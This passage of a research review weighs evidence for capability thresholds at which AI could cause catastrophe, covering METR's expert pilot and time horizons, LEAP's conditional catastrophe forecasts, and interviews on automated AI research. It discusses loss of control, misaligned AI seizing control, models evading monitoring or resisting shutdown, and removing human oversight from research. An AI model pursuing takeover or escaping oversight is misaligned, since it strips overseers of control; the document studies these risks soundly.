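METR describes the results as suggestive only. With eight experts, the median lies halfway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can shift noticeably if one person changes their mind. Participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on some questions, which makes the summary figures even less stable. METR also says that its experts do not represent AI experts in general. People who forecast AI progress may be unusually inclined to expect it to be fast. METR wants to understand the disagreement better before it runs a larger survey.

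For a misalignment threshold, the choice of events is a bigger problem than the sample. METR reports no figures for loss of control or for an AI system acting against its developers' intentions. Energy consumption could double during a boom in which AI systems did exactly what people wanted, and a disaster on the scale of Covid-19 could come from a natural virus or from someone misusing AI. An AI system could also gain lasting control over governments without greatly changing how much energy the world uses. The pilot is therefore much better evidence about whether automated research would speed up AI progress than about whether the result would be a misalignment catastrophe.

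### How close AI is to the pilot's conditions

The day-long condition is no longer a useful dividing line because AI has already passed it. METR's November 2026 capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The best models have a time horizon of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks on which a model is predicted to succeed half the time. GPT-5, which was new when METR published the pilot, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes on an older set of tasks.

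Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that continued, a 27-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours, roughly a month of full-time work, around August 2027. The pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, and a systematic error in the human completion times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would move the August 2027 date by about four months.

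A time horizon of a month would still not meet the pilot's condition that AI do better than human researchers at open-ended projects. METR's time-horizon tasks are self-contained, with clear goals that a computer can score, and a 50% success rate on them doesn't mean outperforming people. METR also notes that agents do substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically. Models have also done poorly at tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

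OpenAI's internal figures suggest a similar gap between benchmarks and research work. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That is close to the success rate that defines METR's horizon, but for tasks of two to four hours instead of 27. The two measurements cover different models and tasks, so the ratio between them is only a rough guide to how much harder real research is. Performance also varied widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing complex inference code, the software that runs a finished model.

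The pilot's strongest condition, a panel's agreement that AI can replace human researchers, seems further from being met. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its staff still set priorities and judged which ideas to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

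But AI can speed up researchers without replacing them. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment in which people had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning a model run faster, using one of two randomly assigned AI models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment compared two AI models, so the speed-up over working without AI is probably larger. However, it covered only one task with a clear measure of success, and other stages of research are slower.

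The best evidence on acceleration comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's central estimate as a roughly twofold increase in the rate of progress, with a range from about 1.3 to 3. METR thinks AI probably caused most of the increase. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers about tenfold to double the rate of progress. Anthropic staff informally estimate that AI speeds them up about twelvefold.

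Outsiders can check only part of this. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The published estimate relies largely on an index of model capabilities, which may not rise in proportion to the logarithm of effective compute. It also compares Anthropic's recent progress with its progress over the preceding year or so, whereas the pilot's baseline was 2018 to 2024.

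Even setting those differences aside, a twofold acceleration is well short of the acceleration in the pilot's question, which was six years of progress at the old rate within two years. A first year at double speed would produce two years of progress, so the second would have to produce four. Whether that could happen depends on whether the acceleration compounds. Cotra thinks it could compound extremely quickly, because better models would speed up the researchers who build the next ones. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks.

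## Catastrophe forecasts under slow and rapid AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks the same people new questions about AI roughly once a month. In the ninth wave, in May and June 2026, panellists estimated the chance that AI would lead to the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity. They gave separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. LEAP is far larger than METR's pilot, and it links a probability of mass death to a written description of what AI can do.

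### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel's first three waves, in which 339 experts took part: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The panel also includes 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

The researchers wanted experts whom policymakers would likely consult. They looked for computer scientists who were highly cited or had written top-rated conference papers, and for economists mainly among people who study AI and technology. Industry experts had contributed to leading models or worked for well-funded AI companies, and policy specialists came from think tanks and research institutes. Invited experts could recommend others. The researchers recruited superforecasters through Good Judgment. Most of the public sample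 had taken part in the institute's earlier online studies, and the researchers weighted their answers to match the US population.

The lists for the four expert groups contained about 4,000 names, and 280 people, or 7%, completed at least one survey. Participants differed from invitees in two ways that could affect answers about risk. 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees, and only 8% worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18%. Murphy and colleagues adjusted the weights to correct for this, and their main results hardly changed. But those results came from the first three waves, which were mostly about AI's progress and adoption. Ties to effective altruism probably matter more for a question about catastrophe, so this check is only weak reassurance about the ninth wave.

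A typical survey has five or six questions. In the early waves, the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey and the median superforecaster 90. Experts receive $2,000 for a full year, and there are prizes for accuracy.

### What the three scenarios describe

The scenarios first appeared in LEAP's opening wave. Each describes what AI can do by the end of 2030:

| Area | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
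|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Reviews the literature like a capable PhD student but rarely solves hard problems in new ways | Automated labs with human assistants make rapid but incremental advances, for example in solar cells | Does years of research in days, weeks or months, producing, for example, tailored cancer cures |
| Freelance software jobs | Does about half of those that take an experienced person eight hours | Does almost all that take up to five days | Does them at least as well as any human freelancer |
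| Office work | Resolves most customer complaints | Could replace nearly all customer service staff | Matches or beats any human in customer service, paralegal and administrative work |
| Writing | Respectable short stories, but novels need heavy rewriting | Novels that a publisher could release after normal editing | Prize-winning novels, which it also turns into films |
| Music | A three-minute song as good as a major-label release | A five-minute song as good as the best releases | An album as good as a Grammy winner |
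| Independent projects | Plans and books a family holiday; does well-defined tasks of up to an hour | Changes the bookings when problems arise; runs business projects lasting several days | Runs a publishing company and a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive |
| Driving | Still cannot drive everywhere a person can | Drives anywhere a person can | Also drives off-road, and is 99.9% safer than human drivers |
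| Household robots | Make coffee and load dishwashers in some modern homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do the same in any American home as fast as most people | Do such chores in any home in the world, repair the plumbing, and beat most people for speed |
| Factory robots | Do precise, repetitive tasks | Switch tasks without much reprogramming | Do all the tasks that need the most dexterity and judgement |

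An ability counts only if AI can perform it about as reliably as a 2025 professional, at no more than the cost of that professional working for the same amount of time. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Respondents were told that progress might be slow in some areas and fast in others, and that they should judge which scenario fits best overall.

AI is a useful assistant in the slow scenario and an effective collaborator in the moderate one. In the rapid scenario it equals or surpasses the best people at most mental and physical work, which is close to high-level machine intelligence in the AI Impacts surveys. This level of capability is well above the minimum for Carlsmith's APS systems, which don't need to be good at manual work such as plumbing. None of the scenarios mentions deception, evading monitoring or resisting shutdown, the abilities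 most often raised in discussions of loss of control. The rapid scenario implies long-range planning, since AI agents run whole companies.

### How the catastrophe forecasts differ

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defines a catastrophe as the death, within a five-year period, of more than 10% of the people alive at its start. The median expert gave these probabilities for one related to AI:

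| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 12.5 | 0.92 points |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 points |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 5 | 8 points |

The institute's headline is that rapid progress makes a catastrophe about five times as likely. That is correct for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is about twelve. The 2030 ratio is very sensitive to small changes in the forecasts because the median under slow progress is only 0.08%. A median of 0.2% would have made the ratio five, and few people can reliably tell a risk of 1 in 500 from one of 1 in 1,250. The difference in percentage points is smallest for 2030 and largest for 2100.

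The 2030 forecasts also cover only about four and a half years, and in the rapid scenario AI may not reach the described level until the end of that period. Nine of the ten percentage points of risk under rapid progress come after 2030.

In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because governments and society have less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

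All three groups also estimated the chance that AI would cause a much smaller event, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by the end of 2050. The medians were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. Superforecasters gave a higher probability than experts here, although they had given far lower probabilities of extinction than experts in earlier studies. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that such an event, if it happened, would happen by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives a rough overall chance of 16% by that year.

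The survey also asked about catastrophes from any cause. Under rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of one by 2100 and a 10% chance of one related to AI. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated AI's share of the total for each respondent, and the median share was 67% under rapid progress and about 30% under slow progress. If AI's 2% under slow progress is 30% of the total, the total is just under 7%, which leaves nearly 5% for other causes, about the same as the 5% under rapid progress. These calculations combine medians, so they are approximate, but they suggest that experts attributed almost all of the extra risk under rapid progress to AI.

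The shares depend on what counts as an AI catastrophe. Respondents who gave AI a large share argued that it was becoming so involved in every route to disaster that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others treated the main alternatives as separate risks. If terrorists used a chatbot to help design a virus, the first group would probably count the pandemic as AI-related, while some of the second group might not. The institute's summary describes the event as "directly caused by AI" in one place and as "AI-related" in others, which is a much broader category.

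### Whether the answers give a threshold

These forecasts look like two points on the curve P(catastrophe | c), with the slow and rapid scenarios as levels of c. Where someone would place the threshold depends as much on the date as on the risk they will tolerate. If they tolerate a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2030, the threshold is above the slow level and no higher than the rapid one. If they tolerate 1% by 2050, it is no higher than the slow level. At a tolerance of 5%, neither level reaches the threshold by 2030, and only the rapid level does by 2050.

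Only the 2030 forecasts are about AI at roughly the stated level. The later forecasts also cover any more capable AI developed after 2030, which for the 2100 forecasts means seventy years of further progress. Answers to the AI Impacts question that assumes HLMI likewise cover any more capable AI that follows HLMI.

The scenarios also change many abilities at once. One respondent may fear the automated researchers in the rapid scenario and another the robots. Even if both gave a 10% chance of catastrophe, a company would not know which ability to test for. A future survey could describe AI that does research at the rapid level and housework at the slow level, show that version to a randomly chosen part of the panel, and compare the answers. That would be more useful for setting a threshold than asking about 2100 again.

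LEAP's outcome also covers more than misalignment. The deaths could come from terrorists using AI, an error in a military system, or AI acting against its developers' intentions. For the smaller event, forecasters most often expected the harm to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure. Autonomous or AI-assisted weapons came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. Few of these require a system with its own aims. LEAP's definition, like the one in the adversarial collaboration, also excludes a takeover that most people survive. The probability of a misalignment catastrophe could therefore be higher or lower than LEAP's estimate.

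A further difficulty is that a difference between two conditional forecasts isn't the effect of the capability. In an invented example, half of all possible futures are races in which companies and governments cut corners. The chance of catastrophe is 10% in a race and 1% otherwise, whatever AI can do. Progress is rapid in 80% of the races and 20% of the other futures, and slow in the rest. Someone who learns that progress was rapid should then think there was an 80% chance of a race:

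P(catastrophe | rapid) = 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 1% = 8.2%

P(catastrophe | slow) = 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 1% = 2.8%

Catastrophe is almost three times as likely in the rapid world, even though capability adds no danger in this example. The bias could also go the other way. If AI turns out to be easy to align, companies will have less reason to slow down, so rapid progress would be a sign of a safer world. The Forecasting Research Institute fairly says only that its scenarios help "partially identify" the additional risk from rapid progress. The panellists' reasoning about the time available to adapt does suggest that they had a causal effect in mind. But that effect comes from how fast AI reaches a capability level, so a threshold defined only by capability level would miss it.

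LEAP's next wave applied the same scenarios to the benefits of AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects American life expectancy in 2100 to be 95 years if progress is rapid and 85 if it is slow. For annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050, the median forecasts are 500,000 under rapid progress and 1.65 million under slow progress. Anyone deciding how much risk to tolerate has to weigh gains like these against the higher chance of catastrophe, though both the gains and the added risk are differences between conditional forecasts.

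### A percentage that was not a probability

Calculating an overall risk from the conditional forecasts requires the probability of each scenario. LEAP's first wave did not ask experts for these probabilities, but the original version of the white paper reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world in 2030 would most closely match the rapid scenario, and a 28% chance for the slow one. The pseudonymous commentator titotal pointed out the error in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Another commentator, Yarrow Bouchard, had noticed it first.

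Three questions had become confused:

- What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
- What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice in 2030?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid" in 2030?

LEAP asked what percentage of the panel would choose a given scenario. A footnote in the white paper described this as the probability of the panel's choice, and the main text reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress.

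The questions can have very different answers. Suppose a respondent gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 85% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share to expect is

0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

According to titotal, LEAP scored this question by squared error, which makes 35% the best answer. Under absolute error, the best answer would have been 20%, the share in the more likely case. Under squared error, a respondent with the same view of the panel who carefully answered 23% would think rapid progress had a chance of less than 5%, while one who misread the question and answered 23% would mean that the chance was 23%.

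Nobody can tell how many respondents interpreted the question each way. It was three and a half pages long, mostly scenarios, and didn't end with a reminder of what respondents were being asked. David Mathers, a superforecaster who took part, said he had misread it. If the people who wrote the survey could confuse the three questions, many respondents probably did too.

The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, a co-author of the white paper, defended the format, saying that researchers can check a prediction about the panel and reward accuracy, whereas people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid. He also said that the error did not affect the report's main findings. titotal accepted that the error concerned one question out of 18, and suggested asking directly for the probability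 of each scenario and adding separate questions that researchers can score. This design seems better, because a scoreable answer is of limited use if nobody knows what the respondent meant.

The error doesn't affect the ninth wave's median probabilities of catastrophe, which assume that the scenario occurs. But because of it, the first wave provides no reliable estimate of how likely either scenario is.

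Bouchard also objected that the slow scenario includes robots that load dishwashers by 2030, when the Metaculus forecast for a reliable household robot was mid-2032. Respondents who expect less progress than the slow scenario have no lower option to choose. But in software, METR's 27-hour time horizon suggests that AI in late 2026 has already passed the slow level, at least on self-contained tasks. Because the scenario covers both robotics and software, respondents may disagree about whether "slow" means a disappointing few years or impressive progress.

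### When experts expect AI to reach such levels

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) later asked directly for the probabilities of the same scenarios. The average economist gave a 61.4% chance to moderate or rapid progress by 2030, leaving 38.6% for slow progress. Experts' disagreement about the long-run economy came mainly from different views of what highly capable AI would do, and much less from when they expected it to arrive. The adversarial collaboration and METR's pilot suggested a similar pattern in disagreement about catastrophic risk.

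LEAP's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This definition doesn't require robots and allows a higher cost than the rapid scenario does, so AGI could arrive while homes and factories still look as they do in the "moderate" scenario.

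The median expert gave an 80% chance that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Assuming they do agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' medians to remove the assumption of agreement gives about a 40% chance by 2050, rather than 50%, and a 20% chance by 2039. This question, like the one titotal criticised, depends on the panel's future opinion, but forecasters were clearly asked for a probability. The panel might also take some years to agree that an existing system is AGI.

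LEAP surveys the same people repeatedly, so it can detect changes of opinion that one-off surveys miss. In the first and eighth waves, panellists rated how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a scale where 8 is comparable to electricity and 9 to agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the average expected rating rose over nine months from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

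Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute underestimated AI's progress at coding. The survey's fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered AI research and development, and was designed to investigate whether AI that improves AI could cause an explosion in capabilities. Most of its questions were about indirect signs of this, such as data centres, hiring and company valuations. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected. A commenter on the results noted that the test was small. It had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

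If the panel underestimated the pace of AI progress, the rapid scenario is more likely than it thought, and so the higher catastrophe forecasts are more likely to be the ones that apply. This error wouldn't make the conditional forecasts wrong, because they already assume that AI reaches the stated level.

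## Interviews with AI researchers about automated AI research

Interviews let researchers say for themselves which abilities matter and why, whereas LEAP's panellists had to fit their expectations into three prewritten scenarios. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about AI that does AI research. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still, faster each time, until it no longer needs people. The interviewers asked what would show that AI had begun to speed up its own development sharply, and what risks this would bring. They didn't ask how capable AI must be to cause a catastrophe.

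### Who took part and how Field counted the answers

Field and colleagues invited 182 people and, in August and September 2025, interviewed the 25 who agreed. They found seven by searching the literature for terms such as "recursive self-improvement", and eight through workshops at two leading AI conferences. The other ten came from recommendations and professional contacts, including contacts from MATS, which trains AI safety researchers and funded the study. Seven participants worked at what Field and colleagues call frontier companies (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic), and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. Field and colleagues describe all 25 as leading researchers, although five were PhD students.

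Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and followed 14 core questions about how AI would speed up research, what companies would do with such systems, and how risky the systems would be. Participants were anonymous and could review their quotations before publication, which presumably helped company employees speak freely.

Field alone read the transcripts and sorted recurring ideas into categories, so there is no check on whether another reader would have counted the same things. To chart where each participant stood, the team had Anthropic's model Claude classify the transcripts one at a time. The example prompt in the appendix includes the participant's type of organisation. This might lead Claude to classify an academic's ambiguous remark as sceptical, for example, which would exaggerate the differences between groups.

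Some of the counts also conflict. According to the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced research systems to themselves, but in the results section the figure is half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question. The counts are best read as rough minimums, because someone who never mentioned an idea in an hour's interview may still agree with it.

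### From coding assistant to automated researcher

Seventeen participants described roughly the same path. AI first makes researchers faster, while people still check its work. It then takes over whole sub-tasks, with people setting the direction. Finally, it runs complete research cycles by itself. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), an essay about the interviews, adds that results improve in this last stage when people stop overseeing the work. One professor expected companies to remove the humans at that point "by all means".

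These stages differ in who decides what to do next, which a productivity figure doesn't measure. One company researcher imagined a first-stage tool that made their coding five times as fast, and a second-stage tool that made them three to five times as fast. Who decides matters for misalignment because a system that chooses and runs its own experiments has more opportunities to act against its developers' intentions than one that completes code on request.

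Another company researcher named a more specific threshold, a "bootstrapping level" at which a model can evaluate its own answers, for instance by ranking them. A model that can't tell which of its answers are good needs a person to choose, so its progress depends on how much time people have. If it can choose well, its developers can train the next model on its best answers. The researcher said that until recently models could not do this, and that once they can, human time will no longer limit progress.

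This threshold is attractive because it concerns one ability that researchers can test on its own. However, a model might cross it in one field long before another, because checking a mathematical proof is far easier than judging a research idea whose value may not be clear for years. A researcher at a large technology company therefore proposed a harder test: whether models get better at evaluating ideas in research areas they were not trained on.

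Fifteen participants distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two of them thought the difficulty was recognising good ideas, since a model can easily produce many ideas. One PhD student argued that very valuable ideas are rare, that experts with decades of experience struggle to spot them, and that models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

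Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, found much the same division when he interviewed eight researchers and engineers for Epoch AI. They considered coding and debugging easier to automate than planning research or interpreting results. They also said that planning is crucial but takes little time, while engineering takes a great deal. This affects how much AI can achieve without good ideas of its own. If AI takes over a share a of a researcher's hours and does that work instantly, the researcher finishes

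1 / (1 − a)

times as fast. One of Owen's participants thought that AI able to implement well-defined experiments would automate 60% of their time, which would make them at most 2.5 times as fast. A tenfold speed-up would require AI to take over 90% of the hours, probably including some of the planning and analysis. The formula ignores the time experiments take to run, so the true gains would be smaller.

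Owen also showed participants two test tasks then in development. In one, an AI agent had to replace a component of a language model with a more efficient version and measure the effect. In the other, it had to fix a timing error in code for graphics chips. Five of the eight participants thought an agent that could do work like the first task would significantly accelerate AI research, and six thought the same about the second.

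The two participants most pessimistic about automation doubted that these abilities would help much, so they could have expected the same technical progress as the others. One said that writing the code yourself is part of understanding a new problem. In a shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024), Owen concludes that essentially all participants thought automating engineering would be enough to speed up research substantially, but that they disagreed about how good the engineering had to be. Asking only when AI would reach a given level would have missed this disagreement about where the threshold lies.

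### The milestones researchers would watch for

Twenty-two of the 25 transcripts in the study by Field and colleagues discuss milestones or evidence that would change the participant's mind. An appendix gives the suggestions in more detail, and they vary widely:

| Milestone | Who suggested it |
|---|---|
| AI completes tasks that take a person 40 hours | Company researcher |
| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | Nonprofit researcher |
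| AI writes 10,000 lines of code, all correct | Professor in China |
| AI trains a model with 7 billion parameters almost unaided | Nonprofit researcher |
| AI invents a new approach to post-training and shows that it works on a fairly large model | PhD student |
| AI becomes more evenly capable across subjects, instead of excelling at mathematics and writing poorly | Start-up founder |
| Companies use their most advanced systems only internally | Forecasting researcher |
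| People can't understand how a model works at all | Company researcher |

The participant who suggested the 40-hour milestone liked it because "you can put it on a calendar". They assumed that METR's time horizon would double every four months and that 40 hours was perhaps five doublings away, which points to spring 2027. Models were ahead of that schedule in METR's November 2026 figures.

The milestone about internal use depends on what companies do, not on a test. Participants gave two main reasons for expecting companies to hold back systems that can do AI research: selling access would help competitors (12 transcripts), and chips that serve customers can't also run research (10 transcripts). If a company earns more by using a model for its own research than by selling it, that is evidence about the model's ability that no benchmark provides, but it's ambiguous because a company may also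 withhold a model for security reasons or because a government has restricted it.

The researcher who made the suggestion about understanding then made two more. The second was a model that no longer reasons in steps people can read. The third was a model whose achievements people couldn't follow even with its best explanation, much as a ten-year-old couldn't follow an explanation of today's language models. A questionnaire listing research tasks would not have produced these three milestones. Most of the others measure how well AI does research, while these measure how well people can supervise it, so they are the closest to loss of control.

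### The specification problem

Field and colleagues also asked about red lines, which they defined more loosely than usual as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments. Participants were divided, and even supporters saw what Field and colleagues call the specification problem. The more precisely someone defines a threshold, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to represent. The forecasting researcher called this "an inherent struggle".

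Training a 7-billion-parameter model unaided is a fairly precise milestone, but a system could pass by following a well-known recipe. Field's essay describes a set-up by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which an agent changes code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change, and repeats. This research cycle runs without a person, but that doesn't show that AI can replace the staff of a leading company. A precise threshold can also miss the danger, because an AI system might greatly accelerate research without ever writing 10,000 lines of error-free code.

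"Autonomous self-improvement" describes the feared process much better, but people could keep disputing whether a company had reached it. One participant's remark about compilers, which translate code into a form a computer can run, suggests that even routine software optimisation might count.

The trade-off may not be quite as strict as the forecasting researcher suggested. The researcher who proposed the tenfold milestone also wanted to measure AI's effect on productivity directly at the leading companies, and five of Owen's eight participants preferred measuring productivity gains to testing agents. Such a measure could be fairly precise and close to what people fear about automated research. The main obstacle is that outsiders can take the measurement only if the companies give them access. Like METR's pilot, it would cover acceleration but not misalignment.

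Participants also worried about the timing of red lines. One former company researcher said a red line set too early could hold back useful work, while one set too late would be useless. A current company researcher thought AI might reach almost any threshold chosen now and turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Another former employee called red lines the "dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy".

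Five participants clearly preferred transparency rules, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. These rules have the same problem, because they must specify what a company has to report. But a badly chosen reporting threshold creates some paperwork, while a badly chosen ban could stop valuable research or permit something dangerous.

### What counts as AI that does research

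The interviewers used the term ASARA, short for AI systems for AI R&D automation. They borrowed it from the researcher Daniel Eth, who uses it for AI that can substitute for any remote R&D worker at a company advancing the state of the art. They told participants that it meant systems "able to meaningfully contribute" to developing frontier models, because they wanted to hear participants' own expectations without leading them.

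This makes the apparent agreement less informative. The coding assistants of 2025 arguably already met the looser definition, so almost anyone could agree that such systems were coming. Eth's definition would exclude an AI that writes excellent code but needs a person to choose the experiments. If one participant pictured that AI and another pictured a company with no human researchers, both could call ASARA a serious risk while meaning very different levels of capability.

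According to the abstract, 20 of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 16 transcripts, participants were sceptical about explosive growth, so at least 11 people (20 + 16 − 25) held both views. They may have thought explosive growth unlikely but terrible, or they may have feared something less dramatic. In 17 transcripts, for example, participants worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it. Asking each person for a single probability would not have revealed this combination of views.

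Open-ended questions can influence answers too. Before asking for milestones, the interviewer asked participants about positive feedback loops and about *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superhuman within a year. The study also defines an intelligence explosion both as "exponential growth in AI capabilities" and as explosive growth "beyond our comprehension", though someone could easily accept the first and reject the second.

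An earlier set of interviews avoided some of this ambiguity by fixing the capability level. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) describes conversations in March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that each person at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, which gives 900 times as much mental labour. They also assumed that computing power for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate. They estimated that AI progress would become 2 to 20 times as fast, and most saw the time needed to run experiments as the main constraint.

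Everyone was considering the same system, so differences in definition probably explain less of that range. But the interviewees objected to the scenario, which describes a kind of AI that may never exist. One said that real AI systems would be much better than people at some things and worse at others. Researchers also expected a company with so much labour to use it to get more computing power.

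### Why company and academic researchers disagree

Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often expected it to need conceptual breakthroughs. Field says that 12 of the 21 participants who addressed this clearly thought continuing to scale up current methods would be enough. All the current company employees reported regular discussions of self-improving AI at work, and some said their leaders encouraged these. Academics often said they had thought little about it, and one said that a researcher who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

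Company researchers attributed the difference mainly to having watched models overcome obstacles that sceptics had said would stop them. One of them thought academics were less well informed than many politicians. Academics pointed to decades of broken promises in AI and to a professional culture that rewards criticism. More sceptical participants added that companies have to impress investors, so they have a reason to exaggerate. Company researchers also acknowledged that strong believers are more likely to leave universities and join companies.

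The interviews don't provide enough evidence to choose between these explanations. If experience inside a company convinces people, those who have left should mostly remain convinced, at least for a while. The four former employees had mixed views, but they may have left because of their doubts. There were also exceptions to the divide. A professor was among the most confident that there was a clear path, saying he saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company researcher expected gradual change and objected to treating self-improvement as all or nothing.

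The recruitment method may also have made the divide look smaller than it is. Many of the academics had published on self-improvement or attended related workshops, so they were probably more open to the idea than most of their colleagues.

Company employees have since raised similar concerns publicly. Nolan reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that staff including Anthropic's chief executive signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to slow AI development. Salesmanship is therefore less convincing as a full explanation, although warning that a product may soon be extraordinarily powerful can also attract investors.

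### From automated research to catastrophe

For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 on behalf of the research organisation FAR AI. He asked them directly whether AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how that would most likely happen. Seven accepted to some degree the scenario in which a misaligned AI system seizes control, and two explicitly rejected it. The sample leaned towards concern, since everyone McLean approached at least partly accepted that AI was an existential risk. But he was unable to interview anyone from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers are among the most pessimistic.

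Ajeya Cotra, Evan Hubinger and David Krueger described the point at which AI can do AI research as a "critical threshold". Krueger, who later co-wrote the study with Field, called it critical because people can make only a few decisions a day, which severely limits the pace of research. He found it highly plausible that the world could go from fairly normal to having superhuman AI out of control in less than a month. Cotra expected the transition to human-level AI and beyond to take between several months and a couple of years.

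Adam Gleave thought much less capability might be enough. He said an AI system about as able as he is could pose a serious risk if it could copy itself and run fairly cheaply. He compared a thousand copies working constantly with the team behind Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. He thought that team had probably had no more than 100 people. On this view, the threshold depends on the cost of running each copy as well as on its ability, so cheaper chips could make a model dangerous even if the model itself didn't change.

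Alex Turner, one of the two who rejected the takeover story, thought language models had turned out to be good at understanding what people want. He could imagine an AI takeover, but only if a person asked for one. Greater capability would make such a request more dangerous, but in his view it would not lead an AI system to seize power on its own.

Gillian Hadfield described a scenario in which companies and governments build AI systems into banking and law before the systems can reliably learn and follow society's rules. People would then stop trusting those institutions, and the economy could collapse in a way that is hard to reverse. More capable AI might make this catastrophe less likely, so her scenario would not fit a threshold defined as the lowest dangerous level of capability.

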